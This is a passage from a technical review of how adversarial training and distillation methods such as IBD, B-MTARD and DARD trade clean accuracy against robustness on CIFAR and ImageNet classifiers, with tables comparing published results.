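Real photographs of different classes seem to be much further apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in several datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by about 54 levels out of 255 in at least one value. An attacker may change each value by up to 8. An attacked training image is therefore at most 8 levels from its original and at least about 46 from any training image of another class, so giving it the label of the nearest training image would always be correct.

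Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate, perfectly robust to perturbations smaller than $r$, and smooth around each image. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which produce networks that either are not smooth enough or generalise badly to new images.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that it can be learned from 50,000 photographs. The perfect classifier in the proof is defined using the true class of every image. Classifying new photographs by finding the training image with the closest pixel values works poorly, however far apart the classes are. The distance between classes was also measured on a finite collection of images, and a larger collection could contain closer pairs from different classes.

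*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in linear regression without label noise, adding correctly labelled perturbed examples to a small training set can increase the error on clean data. This can happen even though the true rule is both accurate and robust, so the two goals would not conflict if data were unlimited.

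For example, suppose an input has three features and the true target is $x_1 + x_3$. The training set contains one input, (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit the training set, which are (0, 0, 1). If a perturbed copy, (1, 1, 0), is added with its correct target of 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1), which give some weight to the irrelevant second feature. If the features are independent with mean zero, and $x_1$ has a variance of 1 and $x_2$ a variance of 9, the mean squared error on clean data rises from 1 to 0.25 × (1 + 9) = 2.5. With enough varied examples, the learner would find the true weights, and the error would be zero.

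In this setting, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. They first train an ordinary model, then use its predictions as labels for extra inputs during robust training. The proof does not cover deep networks, but it suggests that more data should reduce the loss, which researchers can test.

Comparisons of ordinary networks suggest another source of conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and fitted the size of the adversarial perturbations to the models' accuracy:

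$$\ell_\infty\ \text{distance} = \big[4.3\,\ln(1-\mathrm{acc}) + 8.5\big] \times 10^{-2}$$

The distance is 0.033 for a model with 70% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%, so the more accurate model is easier to fool. One explanation is that distinguishing similar classes, such as breeds of dog, requires sensitivity to small differences, which an attacker can exploit. But the trend is a correlation across architectures, and it does not show how much clean accuracy any one of them would lose through adversarial training.

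### Paired changes within single papers

The loss of clean accuracy is easiest to see when one paper trains two methods under similar conditions. Two papers focused on the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness add such comparisons to those from earlier methods. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) introduced B-MTARD, which uses one teacher for clean images and another for attacked ones. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a single robust teacher and averaged its outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Takahashi and colleagues built two extensions on their reproduction of IBD, Double Distillation (DD) and Joint Distillation (JD).

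The table gives each method's result minus the baseline's, in percentage points. The limit is 8/255 unless stated, and the CIFAR-10 networks are all versions of ResNet-18:

| Paper | Data | Method | Baseline | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, best checkpoint | IBD | Standard adversarial training | +0.20 | +4.38 |
| Kuang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, last checkpoint | IBD | Standard adversarial training | −2.21 | +10.47 |
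| Kuang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, best checkpoint | IBD | TRADES | −0.57 | +2.53 |
| Kuang and colleagues | ImageNet, 2/255 | IBD | Fast adversarial training | −3.92 | +5.72 |
| Kuang and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | IBD | Fast adversarial training | −1.06 | +2.92 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ADR | Standard adversarial training | −0.11 | +1.57 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SGLR | Standard adversarial training | +2.2 | +3.5 |
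| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | B-MTARD | Standard adversarial training | +4.00 | +3.95 |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | B-MTARD | TRADES | +5.20 | −1.59 |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | B-MTARD | RSLAD | +4.21 | −3.54 |
| Zou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | DARD | Standard adversarial training | +2.23 | +1.12 |
| Zou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | DARD | ARD | −0.45 | +1.97 |
| Takahashi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | DD | IBD | +0.83 | −0.12 |
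| Takahashi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | JD | IBD | +0.77 | +0.08 |

Fast adversarial training, the ImageNet baseline, attacks each training image with a single step to save computation.

IBD appears to raise clean accuracy slightly compared with standard adversarial training and to lower it compared with TRADES. Both comparisons use the same student, but the direction of the change differs because TRADES has 0.77 points more clean accuracy than standard adversarial training in that paper.

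The gap in clean accuracy between TRADES and standard adversarial training varies across experiments. TRADES is 1.20 points lower in Zhao and colleagues' experiments and 2.69 points lower in the NAMID experiments. NAMID's gains also depend on the baseline. It gains 0.02 points of clean accuracy and 0.25 points under AutoAttack over standard adversarial training, but relative to TRADES it gains 2.71 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.45 points under AutoAttack.

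The choice of checkpoint can affect the comparison as much as the choice of baseline. The clean accuracy of standard adversarial training keeps rising during robust overfitting, from 82.97% to 85.16% in Kuang and colleagues' experiments, while IBD's hardly changes. IBD is slightly more accurate than the baseline on clean data at the best checkpoint but 2.21 points less accurate at the last one, mostly because the baseline improved.

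### Why results from different papers cannot be pooled

Standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 39.01% in the NAMID experiments, 43.49% in Zhao and colleagues', 46.63% in Zou and colleagues' and 47.73% in Kuang and colleagues'. This range of almost nine points is about twice IBD's gain over standard adversarial training. NAMID's 39.26% would look like a loss of 8.5 points against the highest of these baselines, but it is slightly above the baseline in its own experiments.

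Differences in training settings and checkpoint selection could explain the range. The NAMID experiments used batches of 1,024 images, 100 epochs and a weight decay of 0.0002, while Kuang and colleagues used batches of 128, 200 epochs and a weight decay of 0.0005. Kuang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. Zhao and colleagues chose the one with the best average of clean and robust accuracy, which favours higher clean accuracy.

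Differences in accuracy within a paper are more reliable than differences between papers, but they still depend on how carefully the baseline was trained. A method can improve on the baseline in both clean and robust accuracy only because the baseline was undertrained.

### B-MTARD and its balancing rules

A robust teacher usually has lower clean accuracy than a normally trained one, so a student that copies it on clean images copies some unnecessary mistakes. B-MTARD gives each type of image its own teacher. On CIFAR-10, the clean teacher is a ResNet-56 with 93.18% clean accuracy and no robustness, and the robust teacher is the TRADES network with 53.08% under AutoAttack. The loss is

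$$w_{\mathrm{nat}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\mathrm{nat}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + w_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\mathrm{rob}}(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

The robust teacher receives the attacked image $x'$, as in AdaAD, whereas in RSLAD it receives only the clean image. The attack uses the hard label.

Zhao and colleagues found that the two teachers' outputs differed greatly in entropy. They measured this with each teacher's "knowledge scale", $\ln C - H$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's output. It was 2.25 nats for the clean teacher and 1.34 for the robust one. With 10 classes, $\ln C$ is 2.303, so the clean teacher's labels had an entropy of only about 0.05 nats, which makes them almost hard labels, and the robust teacher's had about 0.96.

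One balancing rule adjusts the temperatures after every batch to bring the entropies together:

$$\tau_{\mathrm{nat}} \leftarrow \tau_{\mathrm{nat}} - 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}(H_{\mathrm{nat}} - H_{\mathrm{rob}})$$

The same rule applies to the robust teacher, with the two entropies exchanged. If the clean teacher's labels are too hard, its temperature rises by 0.001 per batch, so it can rise by almost 0.4 in an epoch of about 391 batches. In the earlier cat example, a temperature of about 2.7 changes the natural label from 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, which raises its entropy to 0.75 nats, the same as the robust label's.

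Both temperatures start at 1 in most of the experiments, the lowest value Zhao and colleagues allow. The robust teacher's labels therefore can't become much harder, and the rule works mainly by softening the clean teacher's labels. By the end of training, the two knowledge scales were 1.25 and 1.32 nats.

The other rule adjusts the weights of the two losses. It divides each loss by its value at the start of training to give a relative loss $\tilde L$, then gives more weight to whichever has fallen less:

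$$r_{\mathrm{nat}} = \frac{\tilde L_{\mathrm{nat}}}{\tilde L_{\mathrm{nat}} + \tilde L_{\mathrm{adv}}}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{nat}} \leftarrow 0.025\,r_{\mathrm{nat}} + 0.975\,w_{\mathrm{nat}}$$

If the clean loss has fallen to 20% of its initial value and the adversarial loss to 60%, $r_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is 0.25. A clean weight of 0.5 then falls to 0.494 after one batch and approaches 0.25 if $r_{\mathrm{nat}}$ stays the same. The rule equalises relative progress on the two losses, but this does not guarantee the best balance between the student's clean and adversarial accuracy.

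The temperature rule seems to improve both clean accuracy and robustness. With the loss weights alone, the student reached 87.36% clean accuracy and 46.18% under AutoAttack. Adding the temperature rule raised these to 88.20% and 47.44%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the ResNet-56 clean teacher with a stronger one, a wide residual network with 95.83% clean accuracy, the average of clean and PGD accuracy fell from 69.94% to 69.09%.

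B-MTARD's robustness looks better under PGD than under AutoAttack. With PGD at a small step size, B-MTARD scores 54.40% and TRADES 53.83%, so B-MTARD appears better on both clean accuracy and robustness. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy falls by another 7.0 points, compared with 4.8 for TRADES and 4.7 for RSLAD. Zhao and colleagues argue that B-MTARD's robustness does not come from gradient masking, partly because black-box attacks succeed less often than white-box ones. But their Square Attack used only 100 queries, while the version in AutoAttack uses up to 5,000. The AutoAttack results therefore give a better estimate of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

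B-MTARD also outperforms standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100, by 8.92 points in clean accuracy and 4.22 points under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, it gains 6.73 points of clean accuracy but loses 0.83 points under AutoAttack. Compared with RSLAD, a strong distillation method, B-MTARD produces a student on CIFAR-100 with 6.83 points more clean accuracy and 2.52 points less robust accuracy.

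### Double and Joint Distillation

Takahashi and colleagues added a clean teacher to IBD in July 2026. In DD, the clean teacher provides the label for the clean image, and the robust teacher provides the label and features for the attacked image. JD also matches the student's features to the clean teacher's on clean images, using a separate set of attention weights. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the terms for clean images have a tenth of the weight in the label loss.

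In the setup with nearly equal attention weights, IBD reached 83.25% clean accuracy and 51.81% under AutoAttack. DD reached 84.08% and 51.69%, and JD reached 84.02% and 51.89%. Taken at face value, these results show that the clean teacher adds about 0.8 points of clean accuracy with almost no change in accuracy under AutoAttack.

The gain may also come from a change in the labels for attacked images. The original IBD uses the robust teacher's output on the clean version of the image, while DD and JD use its output on the attacked version. AdaAD makes the same kind of change with only a robust teacher, and Huang and colleagues found that it had about two points more clean accuracy than RSLAD on CIFAR-10. Training an IBD student with the DD and JD labels but no clean teacher would show how much the clean teacher contributes.

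Takahashi and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the random variation in their results is unknown. Wu and colleagues measured standard deviations below 0.2 points for robust accuracy under PGD, while those in the NAMID experiments were about 0.5 points under AutoAttack and between 0.56 and 0.95 on clean images. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large as that of one run. By these measures, changes of −0.12 and +0.08 points in robust accuracy are indistinguishable from zero, and a gain of 0.8 points in clean accuracy from a single comparison could be due to chance.

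The gain in clean accuracy is more convincing across all the settings Takahashi and colleagues tried. They compare DD and JD with IBD under both regularisation setups, without the attention module, at two other values of $\alpha$, and on CIFAR-100. DD and JD have higher clean accuracy than IBD in all 12 comparisons, with a median gain of about 0.8 points, and lower AutoAttack accuracy in 11, with a median loss of about 0.4 points. The comparisons are not independent, because they share teachers and some settings, but they suggest a small real gain in clean accuracy and a smaller real loss of robustness.

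The size of the student also matters. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Student parameters | IBD | DD | JD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.87%, 44.29% | 78.84%, 44.39% | 79.56%, 43.55% |
| 5 million | 81.91%, 48.82% | 82.52%, 48.51% | 82.07%, 48.11% |
| 11 million | 83.62%, 51.78% | 84.08%, 51.69% | 84.02%, 51.89% |
| 21 million | 83.93%, 53.52% | 84.97%, 53.48% | 85.08%, 53.36% |

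In a network with 21 million parameters, the clean teacher raises clean accuracy by more than a point and barely changes robust accuracy. With 1 million parameters, DD has no visible effect, while JD raises clean accuracy by 0.69 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.74. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that a small network cannot absorb information from two very different teachers.

B-MTARD shows a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with B-MTARD instead of RSLAD loses about 0.84 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains, and the smaller MobileNetV2 loses about 0.96. The MobileNetV2 gains 5.89 points of clean accuracy and loses 5.65 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

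Takahashi and colleagues also added B-MTARD's balancing rules to their own methods. With these rules, DD reached 85.12% clean accuracy and 50.37% under AutoAttack, while JD reached 86.77% and 47.14%. For JD, this was a gain of 2.75 percentage points in clean accuracy and a loss of 4.75 under AutoAttack. Here the rules mainly shifted the student towards clean accuracy, with no sign that they improved the trade-off with robustness.

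### What the harmonic mean hides

To rank the methods by a single number, Takahashi and colleagues use the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$. For JD on CIFAR-10 it is

$$\frac{2cr}{c+r} = \frac{2 \times 84.02 \times 51.89}{84.02 + 51.89} = 64.16$$

Different pairs of clean and robust accuracy can produce the same mean. A network with 90% clean and 49.9% robust accuracy would also score about 64.2, as would one with 75% and 56.1%, though the second makes two and a half times as many errors on unperturbed images. Which network is preferable depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm an error does, and the formula includes neither.

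A small change in robust accuracy also affects the harmonic mean $(c/r)^2$ times as much as an equal change in clean accuracy, which for JD is 2.6 times. Zhao and colleagues instead use the ordinary average, which weights the two accuracies equally. Under AutoAttack, B-MTARD has a higher average than RSLAD (67.82 against 67.49) but a lower harmonic mean (61.70 against 63.45).

JD's lead over IBD is small by its own measure. Lowering IBD's $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.85 raises its score from 63.96 to 64.19, slightly above JD's best result, so adjusting one existing setting improves the score as much as adding a teacher. JD's lead over RSLAD is also smaller than it appears. Takahashi and colleagues report a score of 62.91 for RSLAD, but the accuracies they list for it, 83.40% and 51.49%, give 63.67.

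### Averaging one teacher's outputs in DARD

DARD is meant to preserve clean accuracy using a single adversarially trained teacher. Zou and colleagues average the teacher's probabilities for the clean and attacked versions of an image to make the student's label. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 on the clean image and 0.50 on the attacked one, the label gives "cat" 0.60. They describe training the student on attacked images only, although their printed loss also includes a hard-label term for clean images.

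On CIFAR-10, DARD reached 83.56% clean accuracy and 47.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy by 2.54 points and robust accuracy by 2.59. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy still appears in TDARD, a variant that also trains on clean images, although Zou and colleagues claim that the framework eliminates it. On CIFAR-10, TDARD raised clean accuracy by 2.32 points over DARD but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 5.17.

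They also changed the attack used in training. Their attack, DPGD, adapts a method for image segmentation that separates correct predictions from incorrect ones and changes the weight of each group at every step. In segmentation, the pixels of one image share a perturbation, so the weights affect its direction. In classification, each image has its own perturbation, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which stays the same when that image's loss is multiplied by a positive number. Incorrect predictions have a weight of zero in the first step, but after that the weights should have no effect. Any lasting benefit would have to come from the other change, a different loss function called Dice loss.

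DARD is based on the premise that large models are more robust and can pass their robustness on to small ones, but its teacher, a ResNet-56, may be smaller than its student. In its usual CIFAR form, ResNet-56 has fewer than a million parameters, while the ResNet-18 student has about 11 million. If Zou and colleagues used this form, the gain cannot come from the teacher's size. That would fit the evidence from ADR and SGLR that robust soft labels can help even without a superior teacher.

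### Mixing outputs, generating data and increasing scale

Another approach keeps a standard and a robust classifier and combines their outputs at test time. If $p_{\mathrm{std}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{rob}}$ are their probabilities, the mixture is

$$(1-a)\,p_{\mathrm{std}}(x) + a\,p_{\mathrm{rob}}(x)$$

In the worst case, an attack makes the standard classifier give a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture is still correct if the robust classifier puts the right class ahead of every other class by more than $(1-a)/a$. For $a = 0.7$ the required lead is 0.43. For $a = 0.5$ the lead would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the robust classifier needs more than half the weight.

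On clean images, the standard classifier can still correct the robust one. Suppose the robust classifier gives a cat photograph 0.35 for cat and 0.55 for dog, while the standard one gives 0.98 and 0.01. With $a = 0.7$, the mixture gives 0.54 for cat and 0.39 for dog. This works when the robust classifier's top class leads by a little on the clean images it gets wrong and by a lot on the attacked images it gets right.

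Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) increase this difference in *MixedNUTS* by transforming the robust classifier's logits before mixing. On CIFAR-100, they report that clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points, while robust accuracy under attacks designed for the mixture falls by 0.87. This is a much better trade-off than B-MTARD's on the same dataset, where the student gained 6.83 points of clean accuracy over RSLAD and lost 2.52 points of robust accuracy, though the comparison is rough because the starting networks differ greatly. The mixture also has to run both networks on every image.

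More training data can raise both clean and robust accuracy, as the limited-data theory predicts. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) added images from a generative model to CIFAR-10. Its largest network reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% under AutoAttack. The generative model learned from the original 50,000 photographs, so it adds no new photographs of real objects, but it gives the classifier many more training points between the existing ones.

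In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report a WRN-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy, among the strongest results on RobustBench. It beats Mądry and colleagues' network by more than six points on clean images and almost 30 points under AutoAttack. Adversarial training can therefore improve clean accuracy and robustness together, although it is hard to separate the effects of network size and data.

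Scale may not remove the whole cost. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves for the effect of model size and data, which predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They then showed people the attacked images that fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. So the classes that Yang and colleagues measured as widely separated are not always distinct to people at the 8/255 limit. A classifier that kept the original label on such images would be robust by the usual definition but would disagree with people.

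Small students benefit little from a teacher at this level, as Lee and Chung's experiments with the WRN-94-16 and a ResNet-18 student showed.

### The computing cost of a robust teacher

Takahashi and colleagues report that training an IBD student takes 260 minutes on an H100 GPU, and that DD and JD take about one and a half times as long. They count 68.2 million parameters for IBD and 115.4 million for the other two. Most of these appear to belong to the fixed teachers, which take up memory but need no updates.

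These times exclude teacher training. With ten PGD steps, adversarial training needs about 11 forward and backward passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training. The robust teacher in the CIFAR-10 experiments has 46 million parameters, four times as many as the ResNet-18 student, so training it from scratch can take more computation than training the student. A clean teacher of the same size needs about a tenth of the robust one's computation for the same number of epochs.

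Distillation takes less extra training when a suitable teacher already exists or when many students share one. ADR and SGLR need no separate teacher because they use averages of the student itself. After training, a distilled student runs as fast as any other network of its size, while an output mixture still needs both of its networks.

Distillation is harder to justify when the teacher is no larger than the student. In Kuang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, both were ResNet-50s. At 4/255, the IBD student reached 59.10% clean accuracy and 27.74% under AutoAttack, while the teacher reached 64.02% and 34.96%. Anyone who could download the teacher would have had a better classifier on both measures without training a student.
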